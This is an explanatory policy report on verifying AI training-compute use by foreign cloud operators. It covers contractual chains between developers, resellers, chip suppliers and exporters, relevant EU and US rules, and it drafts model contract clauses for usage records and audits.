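# Verifying compute use by third-party providers through contractual chains of customers and intermediaries

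## Why would a regulator need records from a compute provider it cannot regulate?

Lawmakers have begun to tie duties to the amount of computing an AI developer uses, but many developers do that computing on machines that belong to somebody else, sometimes in another country. A regulator may therefore need records of the computing work behind an AI system from a company over which it has no authority. Verification through contractual chains lets the regulator obtain those records by placing a duty on a company within its reach, typically a customer or supplier of the company that holds them, which then demands the records through its commercial contracts. Governments have long used private firms as go-betweens in other fields. Airlines, for example, check the identity of their passengers, and banks keep files on their customers.

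### Compute, chips and rented capacity

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each usually a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). FLOP measures total work, while FLOP per second measures speed, so a slow group of chips running for a year can do as much work as a fast group running for a month.

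An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. A single computer, or node, may hold several chips, a cluster links many nodes to work on one task, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies what they need to run. Training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, took tens of thousands of chips for the leading models of 2024. A cluster of that size costs a great deal up front, so developers often rent one. The customer sends its code and data over a network to the provider's data centre, where the chips process them, and pays by the second or hour for capacity on demand or by the day or month for reserved machines.

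Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and calculate it before release, whereas the model's capabilities can't be tested until it has been trained. The same paper adds that outsiders such as compute providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that compute rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that frontier models need enormous computing resources and that the chips sit in large installations that are hard to hide and that few companies can afford, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

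Compute may still be a poor measure of danger. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, considers the EU's one-dimensional thresholds a significant departure from technological neutrality. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, though *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that this effect is gradual. But a regulator that has a threshold needs to know which side of it a model falls on, even if the threshold is poorly placed.

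### A duty that hangs on a number

The main example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. (The Act calls the developer the "provider", but here "provider" always means the company that sells the use of chips.) The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine whether a model is general-purpose at all.

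The 10^25 threshold may change, since the Commission can amend it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Act's recitals, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. A developer may do these jobs months apart, on different clusters, with different providers, so there may be no single bill that covers the total. Recital 112, in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, gives the developer two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, on the reasoning that developers allocate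 compute in advance and so can know before training ends. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that developers notify the Office when they commit resources for pre-training, in which case a signed rental contract would already be evidence of that commitment.

The developer supplies the compute figure itself. According to the legal publisher Mondaq's summary of the guidelines, it may track its chip use or work from the model's architecture, but it must document its method and stay within a 30% margin of error. A developer whose run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and still be within the margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all three rely on self-reported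 figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

The penalties also fall on the developer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the trade site PPC Land. The procedural rules, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, have been in force since 10 August. They cover model evaluations and the access that developers must give.

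### The chain, and a worked example

Suppose a developer under EU regulation rents 4,096 H100s (a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia) from a reseller for 60 days. The reseller leases the chips from an operator, which bought them from a US supplier and runs them in its data centre outside both the EU and the United States. The regulator wants the operator's records but can penalise only the developer.

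The arrangement is invented but plausible. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) describes Europe's compute as small and fragmented, with too little power at any single site. A European developer with large plans therefore has reason to look abroad. Some chains are shorter because the AI developer also operates the data centre.

| Party | Part in the example | Records it would normally hold |
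|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Sold the H100s to the operator | Sales and delivery papers, the buyer's identity |
| Operator (the compute provider) | Runs the data centre and leases capacity to the reseller | Logs of which chips went to which account and for how long, power and network readings, bills to the reseller |
| Reseller | Rents the capacity on to the developer | The developer's identity and payments, its contracts in both directions |
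| Developer | Trains the model | Code, data, training logs, its own compute estimate |
| End user | Pays to use the finished model | Nothing about the training |

The operator's records are the most valuable to the regulator because the operator is the one monitoring the machines. Heim and colleagues drew on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers to sort the data that providers hold by how easily a customer could falsify them. Customers can fake much of the identifying information, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing data on how much hardware they had and for how many hours. They could disguise patterns of power use or network traffic, though this would probably slow their work. By design, providers normally cannot see customers' code and data. This survey is good evidence of what providers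 collect, but weaker evidence of how long or how carefully a small operator in an unregulated market keeps its logs.

When a developer buys compute through a reseller, the operator's records may name only the reseller, which is its direct customer. The reseller knows who the developer is, but may know nothing about the chips except what the operator chose to put on the invoice. A regulator with only the operator's records could easily learn how much compute was supplied but not which developer received it, and with only the reseller's records it could easily identify the developer but have no trustworthy figure for the amount.

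### Why the operator is out of reach

A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties under EU law wherever it is established, according to the legal directory Chambers in its account of the guidelines. The operator in the example does not place a model on any market, so these duties do not apply to it. It rents out machines in its own country, where EU officials have no power to enter the building or seize a server. Developers can also choose such places deliberately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions as a way to get around checks that depend on where chips are or where suppliers shipped them.

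A regulator may also lack a statute that covers the rental of computing power, even where it has jurisdiction over the provider. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for US compute providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but a later administration revoked it in January 2025. US export law dealt with the shipment of chips. BIS, the agency that administers it, had advised that a company providing only computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes part of that gap for the US by putting duties on chip sellers and foreign data centres, but it gives EU regulators no powers.

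Even if the EU passed a law that named foreign operators, it could have trouble collecting fines from them. A regulator enforces a fine against a bank account, a subsidiary or a flow of local business, and an operator with none of these in the EU could ignore the fine. Its home courts might see no reason to help. But the developer does have something to lose in the EU, because it wants to sell there, and it pays for the operator's services through the reseller.

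### Claims, records and verified records

The example could involve several compute figures, and they deserve different degrees of trust.

The developer may be honest when it states that its run took 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, but it calculated that figure itself and has a stake in the result. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure such results, and the UN board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

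An operator's log showing that 4,096 chips served a certain account between two dates is a usage record. It comes from the party that ran the machines, so the customer could not easily have changed it. But the operator could have, and it has a large customer to keep and perhaps a government that would prefer it to disclose little. A regulator that accepts the log without checking it is still relying on the word of an interested party, as it would be if it relied on the customer.

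A usage record is verified once someone has checked it against evidence that its author does not control. For the operator's log, that evidence might be the power company's meter readings or the US supplier's list of the chips it delivered. The regulator wants a verified record, so a contract that only requires the operator to hand over its logs is not enough.

A claim can differ from the record without being a lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 comes from "recomputation", a common technique in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Both numbers are correct, but under a strict reading of the threshold they fall on different sides of it.

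Checking a single run, however thoroughly, cannot rule out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirming that the declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are from confirming that there are no undeclared uses, which is much harder. To show that no run above a threshold took place, one has to account for every workload in the data centre and show that together they add up to its full capacity (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). A developer cannot do this for a building it shares with other tenants, but the operator might be able to. This is another reason for a regulator to want the operator's records and not just the developer's copies of its own bills.

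### Who, how much, and for what

The regulator in the example needs the records to settle three things, and Heim and colleagues treat each as a separate technical task.

The regulator needs to know who used the chips. An account name is not enough, because the account may belong to the reseller or a shell company, while the duty under the Act rests on the firm behind the model.

The regulator needs to know how much compute the chips delivered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers calculate this for each customer from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. They would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they were active and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached. The example is deliberately close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The 4,096 chips would pass it if they ran near full speed for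 all 60 days, but would fall short at a utilisation of about a third, which Heim and colleagues assume for a large training run.

The regulator also needs to know what the compute was used for. In 60 days, the same cluster could train one large model, train several small ones, or run finished models for users, which is called inference. Only compute used to train a model counts towards that model's threshold. If the whole rental came to less than 10^25 FLOP, the regulator can rule out any single run within it having crossed the threshold on its own, even without knowing what the chips were doing. But the EU's threshold is cumulative, and the developer may have continued the same training on a second cluster rented from another operator. Each operator's records would then show a total below the threshold, and the regulator could add them together only if both sets could be traced to the same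 developer.

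## Which party in the chain can be bound, and what gives it power over the provider?

A regulator could bind the operator's customer, a cloud firm whose capacity others resell, the supplier of the operator's chips, or the exporter that applies for a licence to ship them. Each can withhold something that the holder of the records wants, but some of these threats are much stronger than others.

Legal scholars developed the logic long before companies rented AI chips, mostly with accountants and lawyers in mind. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an auditor has no power of arrest but can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign the company's accounts.

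Kraakman thought such liability made sense only when ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer fail and the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives it has, and the law must be able to make the gatekeeper look for misconduct at a reasonable cost. With compute, the main difficulty is that a developer can rent from another operator and an operator can find other customers.

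*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes a newer arrangement that is closer to the compute case. The law requires a firm to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those it catches breaking the rules. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a bad design would give private firms large and unaccountable power.

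### Binding the customer

The EU could require developers to train models only on chips whose operator has agreed to hand over its usage records. The rule would bind developers, and an operator that refused would lose the rent from every developer it covers.

No AI law in force goes this far, and the EU AI Act probably comes closest. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Metered energy use would provide an independent check on the compute figure, but the annex lets a developer that does not know its energy use estimate it from that same figure.

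A developer is also exempt from keeping this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model has systemic risk. Whether it has systemic risk depends largely on the compute threshold, so a developer that judges its own model to be below the threshold may have no compute documentation to show.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores the request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could presumably use Article 91 to ask for the operator's logs. But a developer can hand over only what it has or can get, and these articles do not require it to secure a right to the operator's records before training starts. By the time the Commission asks, the rental may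 be over and the operator may no longer care about keeping the developer happy. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer for failing to produce logs it never had a right to.

The Act does rely on contracts elsewhere. Once the duties for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 25 will require the maker of such a system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information the maker needs. This covers systems used in hiring, for instance, but not the training compute of general-purpose models. Outside AI law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to include audit rights in cloud contracts for their critical functions, but its aim is the bank's own resilience. So EU law can make a cloud customer demand access from its provider, but it does not yet make AI developers do so to verify compute use.

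*A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent, but a bound developer does, because accurate records might show that its own model is over the threshold. If the penalty for lacking a record is high enough, the developer has every reason to obtain one, but it may prefer one that is wrong.

### Binding the cloud firm that supplies resellers

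Sometimes a regulator can reach the company that runs the machines but not the foreign firms that resell its capacity. The records it lacks are then mainly those that identify the end customer. The most detailed attempt to obtain them is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024). It concerns "infrastructure as a service", the rental of raw computing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

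Under the proposal, US cloud firms would carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do. They would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and the IP addresses it logs in from. They would also identify anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Each US firm would have to make sure its foreign resellers ran the same checks, and give the Department any reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request.

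The proposal also covers training runs. A reseller that knew of a foreign customer's plan to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would report it to the US firm within 15 days, and the US firm would forward the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. The report would include the identities of the customer and its ultimate owner, the chip model, the expected start and completion dates, and the estimated number of operations. A regulator could therefore link a customer to a compute figure from a single document, although the figure might be a forecast.

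The US firm has power over a reseller because the reseller has nothing to resell without an account. If the firm knew that a reseller had not fixed the faults in its customer checks, the firm would have to end the relationship within 30 days. If a reseller kept failing to report training runs, the firm would have to suspend its supply. A US firm that kept supplying the reseller anyway would risk a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $12 million rental, the penalty could reach $24 million. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

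The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin observed that the proposal enforces its requirements on resellers indirectly because the resellers are outside US jurisdiction. It also expected the vaguer duties to be hard to write into a contract that both sides can follow. For example, a US firm would have to drop a reseller if continuing the relationship increased the risk of malicious use.

Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to take effect in 2024, but it was still a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The training reports relied on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, but the customer checks rely on an older order, 13984, so the Department could in principle revive the checks alone. It would still have to decide which models count, because the proposal left the technical conditions to later guidance.

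Even if the rule were final, it would not apply to the operator in the example, because it covers only computing services owned by a US person or operated on US territory.

### Binding the chip supplier

But that operator buys its chips from a US company. A government could forbid the supplier from selling to any operator that won't provide information about its customers and their use of the chips. An operator that refused would lose access to chips that are much harder to replace than a single customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, mention a broader version of the idea from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, who wanted the US to limit sales of its most advanced chips to buyers that agreed to minimum AI standards.

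Chip suppliers may already set such terms. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, Nvidia told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business. The account is second-hand and doesn't cover whether the partners complied or Nvidia checked. An operator can keep to such a cap only if it records where its customers come from, so a commercial condition can create records that a regulator might later want. The closest law to these terms is the Remote Access Rule.

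The supplier's power is greatest just before delivery. Egan and Heim note that once chips have left the country, a government cannot take them back or control their use. After delivery, the supplier's power depends on the operator wanting something else from it, such as repairs or the next generation of chips. A contract that promises monthly usage records for four years may therefore work well with an operator that is still expanding, but badly with one that has bought all the chips it needs. The EU has a further difficulty, because it would have to penalise a US supplier for a sale to a third country.

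### Putting conditions in the export licence

Where a sale needs an export licence, the government can set conditions before it approves the export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in January 2026 for chip sales to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for a group of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the chips must have a total processing performance (TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must certify several things about the buyer.

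Most of the certifications that matter here concern remote users, who rent the chips over a network. The exporter must:

- obtain from the "ultimate consignee", the company that will receive the chips, a description of the know-your-customer checks it uses to keep out prohibited users such as military bodies, and submit this to BIS;
- give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela;
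- verify, if the recipient rents out computing, that it will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users who are not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter is the party bound, but only the recipient can supply most of this information. A recipient that refuses to name its remote users risks losing the shipment, because BIS will return to a presumption of denial for the export license.

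These conditions give BIS names and promises, but no usage records. BIS does not ask how many chips each remote user will rent or for how long, and the list of users covers only those intended at the time of the application. No independent party has to check that list, although an independent laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit. It also expects about 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which doesn't suggest close checks on customers. But BIS could add regular usage reports to these conditions, and an exporter would pass that requirement on in the same way.

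### The sums that each side does

None of these arrangements works unless two companies find it worth their while. The bound party has to prefer obeying the rule to breaking it, and the provider has to prefer disclosing to walking away. Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper can and will prevent misconduct becomes two conditions:

- The bound party complies if *p × F > C*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches a breach, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying.
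- The provider agrees if *G > D + L*, where *G* is the profit it would lose by refusing, *D* is the cost of disclosure and *L* is the profit from customers who would leave because of it.

The developer that rents 4,096 chips for 60 days buys about 5.9 million chip-hours. At €2 per chip-hour (all prices here are invented), the rental costs €11.8 million before the reseller's margin. If operators willing to disclose charge 5% more, or €0.59 million, and lawyers and staff cost another €0.2 million, complying costs €0.79 million. With a €15 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, so the developer complies. At a 5% chance, the expected penalty is €0.75 million, and breaking the rule is slightly cheaper.

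The chance of detection, *p*, depends on what the developer does wrong. If it has no records, the regulator finds out by asking for them, so *p* is close to one. If the records are false, *p* may be very low. A fine large enough to make the developer collect paperwork can therefore be far too small to make it care whether the paperwork is true. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this among the known flaws of the approach: gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

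Suppose a quarter of the rent is profit for the operator, so this rental earns it €2.95 million. Disclosure would cost it €0.4 million a year, and losing customers who value secrecy would cost it another €2 million in annual profit. The operator therefore agrees to disclose only if refusing would cost it more than €2.4 million a year.

| Pressure on the operator | Profit lost by refusing, per year | Decision |
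|---|---|---|
| One bound developer, whose chips would otherwise stand idle | €2.95 million | Agrees |
| One bound developer, where other customers would replace 80% of the profit | €0.59 million | Refuses |
| Five such developers, where others would again replace 80% | €2.95 million | Agrees |
| A bound supplier, which would withhold 16,384 new chips | About €50 million | Agrees |

The last row assumes that customers rent the new chips 70% of the time, at the same price and margin. The results in the other rows depend heavily on how easily the operator can find new customers. When chips are scarce, a single developer has almost no power over an operator with a waiting list, however severely the EU threatens the developer. A rule that covers many developers at once is stronger, because their rents add up and replacing all of them takes longer. Any reseller between the developer and the operator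 makes a similar calculation, and may refuse even if the operator would have agreed.

In every case, an operator that lives mainly off secretive customers will refuse to take part. If those customers brought in €60 million a year, it would give up the new chips to keep that revenue. The operators the regulator most wants to monitor may therefore drop out of the scheme, though they would then have to manage without the supplier's chips.

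The chip supplier has the most power over the operator but may be the most reluctant to use it. Tuch notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. If the supplier makes a profit of €15,000 per chip, refusing an order for 16,384 chips costs it about €246 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed €2.46 billion to make refusal the better choice. A licence avoids part of this problem because the government decides on the sale before it happens, but the exporter still has a reason to accept whatever the buyer tells it.

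### Regulating the provider directly

A regulator with authority over the provider could order it to keep and hand over the records, without relying on contracts. Heim and colleagues argue for such duties as a supplement to the existing rules for AI developers. They propose four roles for compute providers. Providers would protect models and data from theft (securers), log which customers use how much compute (record keepers), check who customers are and whether their activities match what they have reported (verifiers), and limit or cut off the compute of customers who break the rules (enforcers).

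The 2023 know-your-customer proposal by Egan and Heim is narrower and more concrete. The US government would set a threshold in total operations, and providers would apply it using the chip-hours they already bill for. Above the threshold, providers would verify the customer's identity, keep records, report customers that fit a high-risk profile, and refuse service to those the government had barred. Egan and Heim argue that this offers finer control than export rules on chips, because a provider can see how much compute each customer uses and stop the service at any time.

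In Kraakman's terms, the provider is a far better gatekeeper than the developer. It holds the original records, it can end the misconduct by switching off access, and it is usually not the company whose model is in question. A duty imposed directly on the provider also does not depend on intermediate contracts, which can fail. Such a duty is preferable where the regulator can impose one, except perhaps where the provider and the developer belong to the same group.

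Its weakness is that AI work could move to places with looser oversight, so Heim and colleagues hold that success depends on many countries adopting such a scheme. Egan and Heim wrote with the US in mind, where they said most cloud firms were, but they considered consistent international standards essential in the longer term. A rule that bound the developer wherever it trained would remove some of the advantage of moving, so the EU might well want both that rule and the scheme.

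### Asking the host government

The country where the data centre stands can regulate the operator even if the EU and the US cannot. Malaysia, now a major location for data centres, plans to do so. According to The Vanguard USA, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced in November 2026 that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. It had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were running.

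If it works well, this approach could reach further than any contract. A host government can compel every operator on its territory, including those with no European customers and no plans to buy more chips. Without having to persuade a reseller first, it can send inspectors into an operator's building and compare import papers with what they find there. Johari also said that US authorities could ask his government to confirm information, so a foreign regulator might obtain records through an official request.

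The actual plan is more modest. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reported that the bill was expected in Parliament in 2027 and that the duty would cover only chips under US export controls. The ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China but intended to collect customer information under the new requirements. An analyst quoted in the article said that operators had never had to disclose such information and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements with clients. Some operators rent out only space and power to companies that bring their own chips, and may know little about who ultimately uses those chips.

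Chip counts and electricity readings would not show how much compute any one developer uses, and they may not even confirm each other. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of Nvidia's newer B200 as 1,000 watts. A reading of 7 megawatts could therefore mean 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s at full power, before subtracting the power used by cooling and other equipment. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would need physical inventories or some way to track individual chips.

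A host government may also have no law against the activity that worries a foreign regulator. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of high-performance US AI chips since July 2025 (*Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025), but that rule does not clearly cover renting out the computing power of chips that stay in the country. In November 2026, Speedmatrix, a Malaysian cloud company, faced allegations that it may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Johari said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for use in its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Twelve days later, The Jakarta Post reported that he said verification was ongoing.

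Malaysia also needs records from abroad. On 1 December, Johari told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the US for a list of the companies buying them.

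## What must the contracts say?

Unless the host country collects the operator's records itself, the EU in the running example depends on two contracts, one between the developer and the reseller and one between the reseller and the operator. The operator holds the logs, but the developer has no direct contract with it.

### Why every contract has to repeat the duty

A contract creates duties only for those who sign it, a rule lawyers call privity of contract. If the developer's contract with a reseller says that the operator shall keep usage records for five years, the operator has no duty to the developer to do so. At most, the reseller has promised that the operator will keep the records. If the operator doesn't, the developer can claim damages from the reseller or end the contract, but it has no contractual claim to the operator's records.

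The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the reseller to put the same terms in its contract with the operator. The clause must also require the operator to include it in its own subcontracts, as the US defence department's clause for cloud services does. Otherwise, if the operator leases some of its chips from another company, that company has no duty to keep records.

The regulator signs none of these contracts, and in the simplest arrangement it has no rights under them. The developer has a contractual right to the operator's logs, and the law requires the developer to use that right when the regulator asks. This can work under any country's contract law, but it fails if the developer goes bankrupt, and a developer that fears what the logs contain may not try very hard to get them. The regulator is safer if the contracts let it demand the logs itself.

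Whether it could enforce such a right depends on the law that governs each contract. German law lets two parties create an enforceable right for a third. English law generally did not until a 1999 statute, and the parties can still exclude the right in their contract. Irish law still does not, with few exceptions, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Irish Government Plugs Gap in Protection under SCCs*. This became a problem in June 2021, when the EU issued new standard clauses for sending personal data abroad. The clauses give rights to the people whose data a company sends, and Irish companies worried that they could not choose Irish law to govern the clauses.

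The Irish government fixed this within weeks by giving those people an express right to enforce the clauses. Under the Irish Statute Book text, they can also sue a subcontractor that handles their data, and the law treats the claim as one founded on contract. A legislature could give a compute regulator the same kind of right. But the operator may insist that its own country's law govern the contract, and that law might not recognise such rights. A short separate agreement between the operator and either the regulator or the developer would avoid the problem because the operator would have signed it.

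### What two EU laws demand at each link

Article 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers companies that handle personal data for others. The "controller" decides why and how to use the data, the "processor" does the work, and a "sub-processor" does part of it for the processor. In the running example, these roles would correspond to the developer, the reseller and the operator.

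At the first link, the controller and the processor need a written contract. The processor must give the controller all the information needed to show that it meets its obligations, and must allow audits by the controller or an auditor it appoints. At the second link, the processor needs the controller's written permission to hire a sub-processor and must impose the same data-protection obligations on it. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller.

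Article 28 does not spell out what happens at the third link, where the sub-processor hires another company. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance to national data-protection authorities, addressed this after a question from Denmark. Its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) holds that each company must impose the same obligations on the next, though the wording may differ if the substance is the same. The controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain, partly so that it can contact another company if one in the middle becomes unreachable, unwilling or insolvent.

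The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more useful to a regulator because it gives supervisors rights under contracts they did not sign. It covers banks and other financial firms, and its strictest terms apply to technology services that support a critical or important function. For these services, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and the bank's supervisor unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. The bank must also be able to end the contract if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

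The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) deals with the second link. Before signing, the bank must make sure that a subcontractor grants the bank and its supervisors the same contractual rights of access and inspection as the provider does. The bank's contract with the provider must also say that the subcontractor will grant these rights. Since the subcontractor does not sign that contract, the provider is in effect promising to obtain them.

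DORA is less clear about the third link. The regulation calls it essential that banks identify the whole chain of subcontractors, and one could read "subcontractor" to include a subcontractor's own subcontractor. But no article requires a subcontractor to repeat the access terms in its own contracts. According to the law firm Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting under DORA*, an earlier draft of the subcontracting rules would have gone further by requiring banks to monitor the technology risk from subcontractors, although they could have relied on the provider's own information where appropriate. The Commission rejected the draft in January 2025 because this part exceeded the drafters' mandate, according to an opinion by the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the EU's three financial watchdogs. Banks must still assess whether a long or complex chain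 would hinder their own monitoring or their supervisor's.

A compute rule could take the regulator's right of access from DORA and the duty to pass the terms on from the GDPR.

### Model terms for the running example

The following terms fit both contracts. "Supplier" means the company that sells capacity under the contract and "Customer" means the company that buys it, so the reseller is the Supplier in one contract and the Customer in the other. "Developer" and "Regulator" mean the same in both. The time limits and percentages are suggestions.

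The contract must first specify the unit the operator counts. Cloud companies often charge by the "instance", a rented machine that may contain eight chips. On eight-chip machines, the 60-day rental of 4,096 chips comes to 5,898,240 chip-hours but only 737,280 instance-hours. A regulator that confused the two would be wrong by a factor of eight. Electricity use is also worth recording, because it is metered separately and can help check the operator's count.

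> 1\. For every chip that serves the Developer, the Supplier shall record, or have its own supplier record, the chip's model and serial number and the start and end of each period of use. The Supplier shall report the chips' total use in chip-hours and their electricity use in kilowatt-hours.

The operator should sign the record because it ran the machines. A digital signature reveals any later change, so the reseller could not edit the figures undetected, but the operator could still sign false figures. The reseller may not want to tell the operator who the developer is, because the operator could then sell to the developer directly. In that case, the operator could know the developer only by a code number and send the records to an auditor.

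> 2\. If the Supplier runs the chips, it shall sign a usage record every month. Otherwise, it shall obtain a monthly usage record signed by the company that runs them. The record shall go directly to the Developer or to an auditor the Developer names.

The two-year minimum retention period in the US proposal on cloud customers may be too short for a compute regulator, because a developer can resume a model's training much later. The raw logs matter as much as the monthly totals, because an auditor cannot recheck a total without them. The contracts also need to ensure that usage records can be recovered if the provider becomes insolvent, as DORA requires for a bank's data.

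> 3\. The Supplier shall keep the records and the logs behind them for five years after the Developer last uses the chips, even if this contract ends sooner. If the Supplier becomes insolvent or closes, it shall give them to the Developer.

Inspection is harder when an operator has several tenants, because one tenant shouldn't see another's records. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. An independent auditor with a duty of confidentiality is probably the best choice. The developer should also raise inspections before signing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires banks to check in advance whether a provider consents to terms that make audits possible in practice, including on site.

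> 4\. The Customer and the Developer may inspect and copy the records of the Developer's use. The Regulator, and any independent auditor that the Developer or the Regulator appoints, may also inspect the chips and other records they need to check that use. The Supplier shall allow this within ten days of a request. The Developer and the Regulator may enforce clauses 1 to 4 even if they have not signed this contract.

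A reseller could move the developer's work to another operator halfway through the rental, and the new operator might not have agreed to keep records. The two EU laws differ on what happens if the customer doesn't respond to a proposed change. The EDPB treats a request to use a particular sub-processor as refused if it goes unanswered. Under DORA's subcontracting rules, the provider can go ahead if the bank has not objected by the end of the notice period. Refusal is the safer default for compute, because it may be impossible to reconstruct the usage afterwards. But a month's notice would take up half of a 60-day rental, so the annex should also list back-up operators that have already accepted the terms.

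> 5\. The Supplier shall use only chips run by the companies in the annex. It may add a company only after the Customer and the Developer agree in writing. No answer within five days counts as a refusal.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lets controllers check a sample of subcontracts and ask for a copy when they have doubts, instead of collecting every one. The EU's standard clauses let the processor black out business secrets before sharing a copy. A large company may have hundreds of sub-processors, but a developer that rents a training cluster has few contracts to read and could lose its only source of logs if one of them leaves something out, so it should see every contract before work starts.

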